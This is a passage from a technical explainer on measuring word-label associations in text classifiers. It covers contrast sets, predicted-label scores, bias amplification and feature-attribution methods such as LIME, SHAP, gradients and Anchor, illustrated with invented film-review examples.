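Serrano and colleagues found the problem with pairs in real datasets. They weighted the training examples to spread each word's occurrences more evenly over the labels. In SNLI, the average gap between a word's label distribution and an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040 across 3,866 words. But for 200 randomly chosen two-word phrases, the average gap from the overall label distribution rose from 0.059 to 0.122. The gap for phrases also grew in the other two datasets where the weighting had worked for single words.

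Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some associations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, where a default assumption can do harm. The objection seems stronger against balanced training sets than against balanced test sets, because a test set can concentrate on unusual cases without removing the usual ones from the training data.

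Balancing single words is at least feasible when the developers control the text. *Jamp* (2023) presents a Japanese dataset about time that its developers generated from templates. During generation, they ran Gardner and colleagues' test and changed words and templates that were associated with a label. Most words in the finished dataset have no such association.

### Evidence from edited examples

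Another way to reduce artifacts is to edit existing texts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small changes to test examples from ten datasets, usually to change the correct label. One dataset was BoolQ, which pairs yes/no questions from Google searches with Wikipedia paragraphs. The experts changed "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" (no) to "Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series?" (yes). They wrote 339 edited questions from 70 originals. They also edited 488 IMDb film reviews, always reversing the sentiment, for instance by changing "I felt quite sick by the end" to "I felt quite happy by the end".

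The 2021 paper on competency problems compared the associations between words and labels before and after these edits. Many words in the original BoolQ questions were significantly associated with "yes", but almost none in the edited questions had a significant association. The edits made no apparent difference to the overall pattern in the IMDb reviews.

Gardner and colleagues explain the contrast by edit sensitivity, the probability that an edit changed the label, given that the word appears in the edited text. The median across words was 0.429 for BoolQ and 1.00 for IMDb. If 80% of the texts containing a word are positive and editing leaves the word in place, reversing every label changes the share to 20%, which is just as far from an even split. If the editor reverses half the labels, independently of the original label, the share becomes 50%. At a sensitivity of 0.429, it would be 0.8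 × 0.571 + 0.2 × 0.429, or about 54%.

Sentiment words, by contrast, keep their associations because they are swapped to match the new label. An editor who makes a negative review positive might replace "sick" with "happy", so "happy" still appears with a positive label. Together, the mirrored words and the swapped words can leave the edited IMDb reviews with as many associations as the originals.

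The proof behind this explanation assumes that the words an editor changes are independent of each other and of whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues admit that human editors can't meet these assumptions, and they offer the result as a guideline for reversing about half the labels and monitoring the words as the edited data come in. The BoolQ result may also have a simpler cause. If the original questions had more "yes" answers than "no" answers, most common words would lean towards "yes" compared with an even split, and a more equal mix of answers after editing would remove that lean.

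These comparisons use only the edited texts. Combining them with the originals gives a different result when the edits always reverse the label. In the film corpus, "Spielberg" appears in 16 positive and 4 negative reviews. If editors reverse the sentiment of all 20 and leave the name in, the edited versions are 4 positive and 16 negative, and the combined data have 20 of each. "Spielberg" is then no longer associated with either label, while "excellent" probably keeps much of its association, because editors would delete it from most of the reviews they turn negative. An edit sensitivity of 1.00 can therefore be useful if the aim is to remove only the associations of words that don't affect the sentiment.

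## The same scores computed from predicted labels

A predicted-label score applies the data-based formulas to the same documents, with ŷ in place of y. It can therefore differ from the data-based score only because of the documents the classifier misclassifies.

The relation is exact. Take all the documents that contain a word w, and pick a class c. The documents the classifier puts in c are the ones it puts there correctly plus the ones it puts there by mistake. The documents with the ground-truth label c are the ones it puts there correctly plus the ones it leaves out by mistake. Subtracting removes the correct ones:

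P(ŷ = c | w) − P(y = c | w) = P(ŷ = c, y ≠ c | w) − P(y = c, ŷ ≠ c | w)

The left side is the difference between the two shares that the rankings use. The right side is the share of the word's documents wrongly put in c minus the share wrongly left out of it. If c is the positive class, these documents are the false positives and false negatives, respectively.

The film corpus can now have some invented errors, consistent with the earlier counts:

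| Word | Reviews | False positives | False negatives | Labelled positive | Predicted positive | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| excellent | 100 | 8 | 3 | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| Spielberg | 20 | 4 | 0 | 80% | 100% | +20 |
| not | 300 | 15 | 45 | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| plot | 200 | 12 | 12 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The classifier misclassifies 24 of the 200 reviews containing "plot", a slightly higher error rate than for "excellent". But the share for "plot" doesn't change, because 12 errors in one direction cancel 12 in the other.

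The gap depends only on the misclassified documents and the number of documents containing the word. The `wrongly_classified` function in Explabox, a toolkit from National Police Lab AI, returns all the misclassified documents in a split. A developer who sees a large gap for "not" can use it to read the 45 positive reviews that the classifier labeled negative.

### Which words change places

Putting the predicted shares into the formulas for PMI and z gives these scores for the positive class:

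| Word | PMI, ground truth | PMI, predicted | z, ground truth | z, predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| excellent | 0.85 | 0.93 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Spielberg | 0.68 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| not | −0.32 | −0.74 | −3.5 | −6.9 |
| plot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top positive word by PMI is "excellent" in the data but "Spielberg" in the predictions. "Excellent" ranks above "Spielberg" by z in both. Whether using predicted labels changes the ranking can therefore depend on the formula.

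PMI reverses the order because it depends only on the share, and four errors are enough to move the share of a word with 20 reviews from 80% to 100%. The change in z is the net number of errors divided by a term that grows with the square root of n:

z(ŷ) − z(y) = (false positives − false negatives) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) × n )

This gives +1.0 for "excellent", +1.8 for "Spielberg" and −3.5 for "not". The change for "Spielberg" is larger than for "excellent", but "excellent" started 5.3 ahead and still ranks higher. The reversal in PMI is also fragile. If the classifier had predicted negative for one of the 20 "Spielberg" reviews, both words would have a predicted share of 95% and would tie.

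The word "not" changes the most on both scores, but a list of the top positive words wouldn't show this because "not" ranks at the bottom. A developer who looks only at which words enter or leave the top 25 can miss the classifier's largest systematic error.

The formula for the change in z assumes that p₀ is the same for both lists, which is true here because the classifier labels as many reviews positive as the dataset does. If it predicted positive for 550 reviews instead of 500, with the "plot" reviews still split evenly, the PMI of "plot" would fall to −0.14 even though the errors in its own reviews cancel. The higher overall share of positive predictions would lower every word's PMI by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect the order by PMI. The order by z could change, because the shift in z is larger for frequent words. "Plot" would get −1.4, and a word in 900 reviews with the same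 even split would get −3.0.

### Measuring how far two lists agree

The simplest measure is top-k overlap, the number of words that appear in both top-k lists divided by k. For positive PMI in the film corpus, the overlap is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. Top-k overlap doesn't depend on the order within the lists or on anything below the cutoff. Some people divide instead by the number of different words in the two lists combined, which gives a lower figure when the lists only partly match. Two lists of 25 words with 20 in common have an overlap of 0.80 by the first method and 0.67 by the second, so a reported overlap is hard to interpret without k and the denominator.

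Rank correlation uses the whole list. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( m(m² − 1) )

where m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The four words have a ρ of 0.8 by PMI and 1 by z.

Over a full vocabulary, ρ can stay high even when a handful of frequent words move far in the ranking, because most words are rare. If the classifier correctly labels the few documents that contain a rare word, that word has the same share in both lists, and thousands of such words can outweigh the few that move.

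Neither measure shows whether a difference might be due to the particular documents in the test set. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate this. The developer draws 1,000 reviews at random from the 1,000 in the corpus, allowing repeats, recomputes both lists, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the results is the bootstrap interval. Each review has to keep both its labels, because the two lists come from the same reviews. For "not", the interval for the gap is then roughly −15 to −5 points. Treating the lists as unrelated samples would widen it to about −18 to −2.

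The interval for "excellent" is about −1 to +11 points, so its gap could easily be chance. The interval for "Spielberg" is about +5 to +40 points, but the bootstrap understates the uncertainty in that word's predicted share. All 20 of its reviews are predicted positive, so every resample gives a share of 100% and the interval for the share has no width. The same problem affects the words PMI ranks highest, because their shares are also 100%.

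Resampling documents also leaves the classifier fixed. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, note that retraining a model from a different random starting point tends to change its accuracy very little but its fairness measures more. A claim about a type of classifier, rather than one trained copy, should therefore be tested on several copies trained from different starting points.

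### When the classifier makes no errors

If a classifier makes no errors on a dataset, the data-based and predicted-label rankings for that dataset are identical. Both rankings come from applying the same formula to the documents and their labels, and with no errors the predicted labels are the same as the ground-truth labels. This holds for PMI, mutual information, ζ, z, and any other score computed only from documents and labels, regardless of which words the classifier uses.

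Suppose every positive review in a test set contains both "masterpiece" and "Spielberg", and no negative review contains either. Classifier A predicts positive if a review contains "masterpiece" and negative otherwise. Classifier B does the same with "Spielberg". Both classify every review in the test set correctly, so their predicted-label rankings are identical to each other and to the data-based ranking. But if the developer deletes "Spielberg" from every review, A's predictions stay the same, while B predicts negative for every review. The two classifiers would also disagree about a new review that contains "Spielberg" but not "masterpiece".

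Verma's fake-news corpus comes close to this. A model could still separate real from fake articles almost perfectly after Verma removed the name "Reuters". If we grouped the original articles by that model's predictions and counted the words in each group, "Reuters" would still rank near the top for real news, even though the name was never in the model's input.

A low error rate also keeps the gap small for common words. If a classifier makes E errors, the gap for a word in n documents can't be larger than E/n. With 20 errors on 1,000 reviews, the share for a word in 300 of them can move by at most 6.7 points, whether the classifier depends on the word or ignores it. The share for a word in only 20 reviews could move by as much as 100 points.

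*Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) studies classifiers that fit their training labels perfectly, as many neural networks and decision trees do. For such a classifier, the two rankings on the training set are identical.

Their experiments suggest that the rankings may also be similar on test data, even when the classifier makes many errors. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to separate animals from objects after relabelling 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. On new images, the classifier labelled roughly 30% of cats as objects, and its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, even though the training labels didn't identify which animals were cats. In another, 22.4% of the dogs in a set of photographs were terriers, and the network AlexNet classified 20.9% of the dogs as terriers. It was wrong about whether a dog was a terrier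 9% of the time, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled, as they do for "plot".

Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this happens for any feature that the same type of classifier could learn to recognise from the same number of examples. A text classifier can seemingly learn to recognise the presence of a particular word easily, so if the conjecture holds, the gaps should be small for many words. But their evidence comes from images and tables, and the cat result disappeared when they stopped training before the network had fit all the labels.

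A predicted-label score thus locates net errors. It does not establish that the classifier relies on the word.

Some researchers nonetheless use predicted labels, on the grounds that doing so makes a word list about the model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give this reason for using them in the keyword lists of *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*. For each word, they add up its attention weights (the proportions in which the network combines the words of a document) over all training documents with a given predicted label, then divide by the word's total frequency plus a smoothing constant. If every attention weight were 1, the result would be close to the share of the word's occurrences that appear under that predicted label.

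The models that Shi and colleagues tested on film reviews had accuracies of 89% to 94% on test data, and they were probably more accurate on the training data used for the lists. So replacing the true labels y with the predicted labels ŷ can't have changed the shares of common words much. Most of the lists' information about the model must therefore come from the attention weights.

### Dependence on labels, predictions and errors

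PMI and z are computed for one word at a time, so a word gets credit for the effects of the words that appear with it. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, make the same comparison between labels and predictions using a score computed from features together. A feature is any input to a model, such as a person's age or the presence of a word.

They use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's payoff among its players. Here the players are features, and the payoff C(S) is the strength of the statistical dependence between an outcome and a set of features S. With two features, the value of the first is

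φ₁ = ½ [ C({1}) − C(∅) ] + ½ [ C({1, 2}) − C({2}) ]

This is the average of what feature 1 adds on its own and what it adds when feature 2 is already included. With more features, the average covers sets of other features of every size. Fryer and colleagues mostly measure dependence by distance correlation, which is zero only if the outcome and the features are independent. Ordinary correlation can be zero even when one variable completely determines the other.

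They calculate three sets of values, which differ only in the outcome:

- Attributed dependence on labels (ADL) uses the ground-truth outcome y and needs no model.
- Attributed dependence on predictions (ADP) uses the model's output ŷ.
- Attributed dependence on residuals (ADR) uses the errors, y − ŷ.

To test the method, they simulated data from a known formula:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + 5·X₃·X₄·X₅ + ε

X₁, X₂ and X₃ are random numbers centred on zero, X₄ and X₅ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ε is a small amount of noise. X₃ therefore matters only when X₄ and X₅ are both 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The linear model fitted to this data gives each feature its own weight but has no products of features, so it can't represent this rule. The best fit gives X₃ a weight of about 5 × ¼ = 1.25 in every case and gives X₄ and X₅ weights near zero.

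The comparison reveals this mistake. ADP was significantly higher than ADL for X₃, significantly lower for X₄ and X₅, and not significantly different for X₁ and X₂. ADR was positive for the three features in the product and negative for the other two. When Fryer and colleagues added the product to the model, the differences between ADL and ADP were no longer significant. They counted a difference as significant if the bootstrap intervals, based on 100 resamples, did not overlap.

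They also tried the method on a US health survey, with a model of the risk of death trained on equal numbers of men and women. The predictions depended more on age than the outcomes did. For systolic blood pressure, ADP was lower than ADL when they tested the model on women only, but not when they tested it on men or a balanced group. They present this as a proof of concept, not a medical finding.

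None of their data are text, and the method would be hard to apply to a whole vocabulary. Fifteen features form 32,768 subsets, and the number doubles with each new feature. A developer could still use it on a few chosen words, and ADR might then add something that the gap leaves out. If positive is 1 and negative is 0, the residual is −1 for a false positive, 1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct prediction. The residuals for "plot" average zero, but distance correlation also responds to their spread, so it could detect whether reviews with "plot" have more errors than other reviews.

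ADP still doesn't measure reliance. In the test set where "masterpiece" and "Spielberg" always occur together, either word alone has the same dependence with the predictions as both together, so each gets half the total, whether the predictions come from classifier A or classifier B. Fryer and colleagues distinguish the statistical dependence they measure from how a model's output depends on the values of its inputs.

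### Estimating attributions without querying the model

A regulator or a rejected loan applicant may have a record of a model's inputs and predictions but no way to run the model on altered inputs. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, try to estimate SHAP attributions in this situation. SHAP is a popular method that uses Shapley values to divide a single prediction among the input's features.

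Fonseca and Stoyanovich train a neural network, ExplainerPFN, to predict SHAP attributions from a classifier's inputs and predictions. To create training examples, they generate random datasets, train a small classifier on each, and calculate its SHAP attributions. ExplainerPFN then predicts attributions for a real dataset without querying the classifier that made the predictions.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that the problem has no unique solution, because models with identical predictions can have different attributions, as classifiers A and B do. ExplainerPFN would receive the same reviews and predictions from both, so it would return the same attributions, which would be wrong for at least one of them. Its estimate is an average over the models that could plausibly have produced the predictions, given the kinds of model in its training. Fonseca and Stoyanovich describe such an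 explanation as true to the data and not to the model.

The correlation between the method's estimates and the exact SHAP values of a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across 11 datasets, with a median of 0.44. The method had seen none of the real attributions, yet it sometimes did better than methods that had seen between two and ten of them. But its estimates got worse as the number of features grew, and these datasets were small tables, not documents with a vocabulary of thousands of words. An average over plausible models is also least useful for finding a classifier that relies on something unusual, which is often the purpose of an audit.

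### Bias amplification

In the film corpus, associations between words and labels tend to be stronger in the predictions than in the data. "Excellent" and "Spielberg" lean towards positive in the data and lean further in the predictions, as "not" does towards negative. Researchers call this bias amplification, though they usually use the term for associations that involve a social group.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a measure of amplification for models that label images with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity, the measure compares the share of images with a man in the main role in the training labels with the share in a model's predictions on new images. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images according to the training labels and 16% according to the predictions. For serving, the share fell from 40% to 12%. Across 212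 verbs, amplification averaged 5 percentage points, although fewer than half of the verbs showed any.

This comparison changes both the labels and the images, so it depends on Zhao and colleagues' assumption that both sets of images come from the same distribution. It also mixes two kinds of error, because the model predicts the person's gender as well as the activity or object. Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed predictions for a second image collection, in which the share of keyboard images showing men had risen from 70% to 83%. They found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men, and that the increase came from predicting "man" too often in images with keyboards.

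Their own measure separates the two directions. For the direction from a group to a class, it starts from

Δ = P(predicted class | group) − P(true class | group)

which is the gap in the error identity, with a group in place of a word. The measure reverses the sign of Δ if the group and the class occur together less often than they would by chance, so that a positive value always means amplification. For the positive class in the film corpus, it is 5 points for "excellent", 20 for "Spielberg", 10 for "not" and 0 for "plot". Text classification is simpler than the image case, because software can look up whether a document contains a word and doesn't have to predict it. Wang and Russakovsky also note that a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification, and that the arrow in their measure's name isn't a claim about causes.

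The measure can miss an association that the classifier introduces when the data have none. Suppose the classifier had predicted positive for 120 of the 200 "plot" reviews, of which the dataset labels half positive and half negative. The gap would be +10 points for positive and −10 for negative. Because the data favor neither label, the measure multiplies both gaps by the same sign, so they average to zero. *DPA* (2024) identifies balanced datasets as a weakness of the earlier measures and proposes an alternative based on predictability.

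Amplification can also come from a decision threshold. Zhao and colleagues' model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images in the second collection, when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold to correct this, amplification by the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction had reduced it only to 0.021. A developer should therefore check whether a classifier predicts the class too often overall before attributing a gap to what it has learned about a word.

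*Bias in Bios* (2019) finds a related effect in text. Its classifiers predict people's occupations from short biographies, and they tend to miss a larger share of women than of men in occupations where women are a minority. In one such occupation, women made up 11.6% of the people the classifier identified correctly, less than their share of the occupation. A list based on predicted labels would also include false positives, which could widen the gap or close it.

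In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) investigated when amplification occurs by training image classifiers on data with an artificial association. They inverted more of the images in one class than in the other. The classifiers consistently exaggerated the association between inversion and class, unless it was absent or nearly total. Very small networks exaggerated it most, probably because they had to depend on whatever was easiest to recognise. Early in training, classifiers strongly exaggerated the association if inversion was easier to recognise than the class, and understated it if the class was easier. If this carries over to text, a director's name is a likely candidate for amplification, because it is much easier to detect than a review's overall opinion.

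*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) traces part of the problem to features that are only moderately predictive. The usual training methods can overestimate many of these features when there is too little training data. Removing selected features reduced the amplification without harming accuracy.

These findings don't fit easily with Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture. A network could learn to recognise inverted images with 96% to 100% accuracy, so under the conjecture, a classifier that fits its training labels perfectly should reproduce the association with inversion almost exactly rather than exaggerate it. But the conjecture allows small differences. Hall and colleagues also penalised large weights and randomly cropped the training images, so their networks may not have fitted every label.

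## Scores that measure whether the classifier uses a word

If "masterpiece" and "Spielberg" always appear together, counting words by predicted label can't show which of them a classifier uses. To find out, a developer has to read the classifier's internal numbers or run it on altered documents. Different ways of doing this often produce different rankings, sometimes because they measure different things and sometimes because one of them is wrong.

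### Weights and surrogates

A linear classifier already contains a reliance score for every word. It computes

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where xⱼ is the number of times word j occurs, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant, and it turns s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Deleting a word that occurs once changes s by exactly its weight, whatever else the document contains. When the linear model is itself the classifier under examination, the weights are simply what it uses, even if training split the credit between words that occur together.

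Deleting a word changes the probability by an amount that depends on s. If the word's weight is 1, deleting it lowers the probability from 73% to 50% if s was 1, but only from 99.3% to 98.2% if s was 5. A word that occurs in none of the test documents has no effect on the test predictions, however large its weight.

Most modern classifiers have no single weight per word, so developers often substitute the weights of a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the classifier. The version that takes the least compute is a logistic regression fitted to predict the classifier's labels from the original documents. It needs no access to the classifier beyond its predictions, and it accounts for words that occur together. But like simpler predicted-label scores, it can't separate classifier A, which uses only "masterpiece", from classifier B, which uses only "Spielberg", because they make the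 same predictions on those documents.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoid this problem by fitting the surrogate to altered copies of one document. Their method, LIME, is the one behind TextExplainer in ELI5, which deletes random words from thousands of copies and trains a simple model on the classifier's probabilities for them. In LIME, each copy has a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, and the simple model is a linear one that uses at most K words. The fit minimises

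Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )², with π(z) = exp( −D(z)² / σ² )

where f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's prediction, D(z) is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls. The surrogate's weights are the attributions. For classifier B, the copies that keep "Spielberg" are all positive and the others are all negative, so LIME gives "Spielberg" all the credit and "masterpiece" none. For classifier A it does the reverse.

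Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words, at most ten, each prediction depended on. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. They also used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and LIME highlighted "Posting", a word from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were about atheism. They say that studying the raw data would not have revealed the problem. Someone reading posts one by one might well have missed it, but a data-based ranking would have put "Posting" close to the top. LIME added evidence that the classifier used the word.

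LIME assumes that the effects of words roughly add up for texts close to the original, and that whole words are the right units. ELI5 shows what happens when these assumptions fail. One artificial classifier predicted the medical class if a text contained "medication" or had an odd number of characters. LIME found "medication" but missed the length rule. Its surrogate matched the classifier on only 79% of new altered copies, and such low agreement is a warning sign. Another classifier used strings of four or five characters. The surrogate matched it on 92% of copies although the two worked differently, because the copies were made only by removing whole words, which didn't expose the difference. High agreement is therefore good evidence only if the copies vary in ways that affect the classifier's predictions.

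### Deleting a word, inserting it or giving it alone

A developer can also test one word without a surrogate, just by running the classifier. The deletion score is the average fall in the probability of a class when the word is removed from the documents that contain it. The insertion score is the average rise when the word is added to documents that lack it.

Deletion and insertion scores for the same word can be very different. Suppose the classifier from the film corpus gives the 20 reviews containing "Spielberg" an average positive probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.93 when the name is deleted. The deletion score is 0.02. If adding the name to negative reviews raises their average from 0.10 to 0.35, the insertion score is 0.25. The difference may arise because the reviews that mention Spielberg contain enough other praise to keep the probability high without the name, while negative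 reviews contain little praise, so adding the name has a larger effect.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, inserted whole sentences to keep the text natural. Their classifier labelled toy reviews as spam or genuine. When they added "It is just a small item" to every review whose label was the opposite of the one "small" favoured, accuracy fell by 60%. With "usual" in place of "small", it fell by 8%. The version with "usual" is a control, because the larger fall could otherwise have come from "just" or from the extra length. They wrote these sentences by hand for a few high-ranking words, so the results show that single words can have large effects, but not how large the effects usually are.

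Replacing a word can also keep the text natural, but it only compares two words. Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features*, describe a toxicity classifier that gave a probability of 0.17 to a sentence calling a politician "an awesome man" and 0.89 to one calling the same politician "an intellectual". We can't tell from this pair alone whether "intellectual" raises the probability or "awesome man" lowers it.

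Ventura and colleagues also point out that deleting one word from a long text may change very little, so they delete groups of words, such as all the adjectives, a whole sentence, or words that the network represents similarly. This finds effects that single deletions miss, but it doesn't give a score for each word.

The simplest test is to give the classifier a one-word document and compare the output with its output for an empty document. This takes one run per word in the vocabulary, and for a linear classifier it recovers the word's weight exactly. It's much less reliable for a neural network, which probably never saw a one-word document in training. The test also removes the context that some words depend on, such as the phrase that "not" negates.

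### Shapley values and gradients

The Shapley formula that Fryer and colleagues used for whole datasets can also divide up a single prediction. The payoff is now the classifier's output when the document keeps only some of its words. For a document of two words, a word's Shapley value is the average of two scores from the previous section's tests, giving the word alone and deleting it from the full document. Suppose a review contains just "masterpiece" and "moving", and the output is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The scores for "masterpiece" depend on the classifier's rule:

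| The classifier predicts positive if the review contains | "masterpiece" alone | Deleting "masterpiece" | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "masterpiece" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| either word | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| both words | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| "moving" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either of two words is enough for the prediction, deleting one word at a time gives both a score of zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on them. The Shapley value gives each word ½ instead, but it also gives each word ½ when the classifier requires both, so it doesn't show how the words combine. Most documents have too many subsets of words for an exact calculation, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

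Gradient methods need access to a neural network's internals, but they don't need thousands of altered texts. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each number changes slightly. To get one score per word, a developer can take the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative and so doesn't show whether the word raises or lowers the output. Or they can multiply each number in the gradient by the matching number in the word's vector and add up the products ("gradient times input"), which gives a positive or negative score.

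A gradient can be close to zero for a word that matters if the classifier is already so confident that small changes make no difference. Integrated gradients address this by moving in m steps from a baseline vector b, which stands for the absence of the word, to the word's actual vector x:

attribution = (x − b) · (1/m) Σₖ gradient at b + (k/m)(x − b)

All the words move together, and the formula averages each word's gradient along the way. The baseline can be a vector of zeros or the vector of a special token for masked, unknown or missing words. The choice is somewhat arbitrary but can greatly affect the result.

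The output can be either the probability or the score s before its conversion to a probability. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found that the choice made little difference to how plain gradients ranked the words of a document. This is expected with two classes, because the conversion multiplies every word's gradient by the same number, p(1 − p). The choice does matter for scores added up over many documents, because this factor is 0.25 for a document with a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. A list built from probability gradients therefore mostly reflects documents about which the classifier was unsure.

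### From single documents to one list

Turning local attributions into a global ranking requires a rule for combining a word's scores from all the documents that contain it. If the rule averages signed scores, positive and negative scores can cancel. For example, if "not" gets +0.3 in "not bad" and −0.3 in "not good", its average is zero even though the classifier uses it both times. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by taking the square root of the sum of the absolute values.

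Mor and colleagues compare several rules using Anchor, a local method that either selects a word or doesn't. To test a word, Anchor keeps it in place, masks a random selection of the others and uses a language model to fill the gaps. It selects the word if the classifier's prediction stays the same in at least a set share of the resulting texts. Common words sometimes pass this test by chance, for instance when the classifier would have made the same prediction without them.

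For a word w and a predicted class c, let A⁺ be the number of occurrences that Anchor selects and A⁻ the number that it doesn't. Two of the rules are

count rule = √A⁺

share rule = A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻)

If Anchor selects a word in all 5 of its occurrences, the word scores 2.24 by the count rule and 1.00 by the share rule. A word that it selects in 60 of 300 occurrences scores 7.75 and 0.20, so the two rules rank these words in opposite orders. The square root in the count rule does not affect the ranking, because √A⁺ and A⁺ put words in the same order.

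The entropy rule lowers the count score of words that Anchor selects for several classes. It divides each word's count score for a class by the total of its count scores for all classes, computes the entropy H of these shares (which is high when they are nearly equal), and sets

entropy rule = ( 1 − (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min) ) × √A⁺

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies in the vocabulary. Suppose Anchor selects the second word 60 times in positive predictions and 15 times in negative ones, and the entropies run from 0 to 1 bit. The square roots are 7.75 and 3.87, so the shares are two thirds and one third, H is 0.92, and the positive score drops from 7.75 to 0.63. That is below the 2.24 of the rare word, if Anchor selects the rare word only for positive. A word like "not" could score zero under this rule because the classifier uses it equally for both classes. In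 practice, Mor and colleagues found that Anchor rarely selected a word for more than one class, so the entropy and count rules gave similar results.

They propose a fourth rule, which assumes that a share 1 − α of the selections are mistakes. With α = 0.5, as in their experiments, it ranks words by

2 × (the word's share of all selections) − (the word's share of all non-selections)

To illustrate, suppose Anchor makes 2,000 selections in the documents predicted to be positive and leaves 50,000 occurrences unselected. The counts for these three words are invented:

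| Word | Selected | Not selected | Count rule | Share rule | Fourth rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| sublime | 5 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| moving | 60 | 240 | 7.75 | 0.20 | 0.055 |
| the | 100 | 4,900 | 10.00 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Each rule puts a different word first. Mor and colleagues' lists for genuine toy reviews follow the same pattern. The count rule's top ten included "it", "the", "to" and "was". The share rule's top ten were rare words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The fourth rule kept "not" and "but" and added "waste" and "price".

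To compare the lists, they deleted the top 20 words one after another from all the documents and measured the average fall in the class's probability. The share rule did worst. The other three did about equally well, and Mor and colleagues prefer the fourth mainly because its words are more informative to a reader. That is a good reason to choose it for a report, but not evidence that the classifier ignores "it" and "the". The fourth rule also beat a plain predicted-label score, which is the share of a word's documents that the classifier assigns to the class. That score was a weak baseline because, like the share rule, it puts rare words first.

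Computing time also affects what people measure. Mor and colleagues took almost two days to apply the published Anchor software to 10,000 documents, and better code cut this to just over an hour. Their further shortcuts made it up to 30 times faster, partly by skipping function words and words with fewer than five occurrences. A list that skips function words would not reveal that a classifier depended on "the". Mor and colleagues also limited the datasets to documents of at most 200 characters, because each word matters less in a longer text.

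### Why an attribution may be wrong

Bastings and colleagues give an example similar to the "Spielberg" question, in which they applied four methods to a classifier's prediction for one sentence from a film review. The length of the gradient ranked "eastwood" as the most important word. Gradient times input and LIME both gave it the lowest score, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier responds to famous names could have found support for either answer, depending on the method. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) also found that methods can contradict each other about the same text.

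Altered documents are one source of error. A review with half its words missing isn't like anything people write, so the classifier's response may reflect the strangeness of the text as well as the missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that masking is a valid test only for a model that saw masked text in training. Results from Bastings and colleagues support this. For BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, LIME usually worked better when they replaced words with the unknown-word token than with BERT's own mask token. They suggest this is because training for the classification task included the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

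Filling the gaps with plausible words, as Anchor does, makes the text more natural. But the language model may fill the gap in "a ___ by Spielberg" with "masterpiece", and then the test no longer isolates the effect of "Spielberg". Gradients can be computed without altering the text, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* objects that they measure only sensitivity to tiny changes, and removing a word is not a tiny change.

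It's also hard to check attributions by deleting words. Atanasova and colleagues mask the 10% of words with the highest attributions, then the top 20% and so on, and measure how quickly performance falls. They found gradient methods best overall. But this check uses the same unnatural texts. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that it also fails when either of two words is enough for the prediction, because deleting the first one changes nothing and makes a correct attribution look wrong.

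These errors matter especially when comparing a data-based ranking with a reliance ranking. If "Spielberg" ranks high in the data and low by attribution, the classifier may have learned to ignore the name, or it may rely on the name in a way the attribution method missed.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

One way to test whether a method misses words is to train a classifier that has to use a known word. Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial tokens into copies of real texts and set the labels according to the tokens. Adding these copies to the original training data made it 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token determined the label, and in a harder version, the order of two tokens did.

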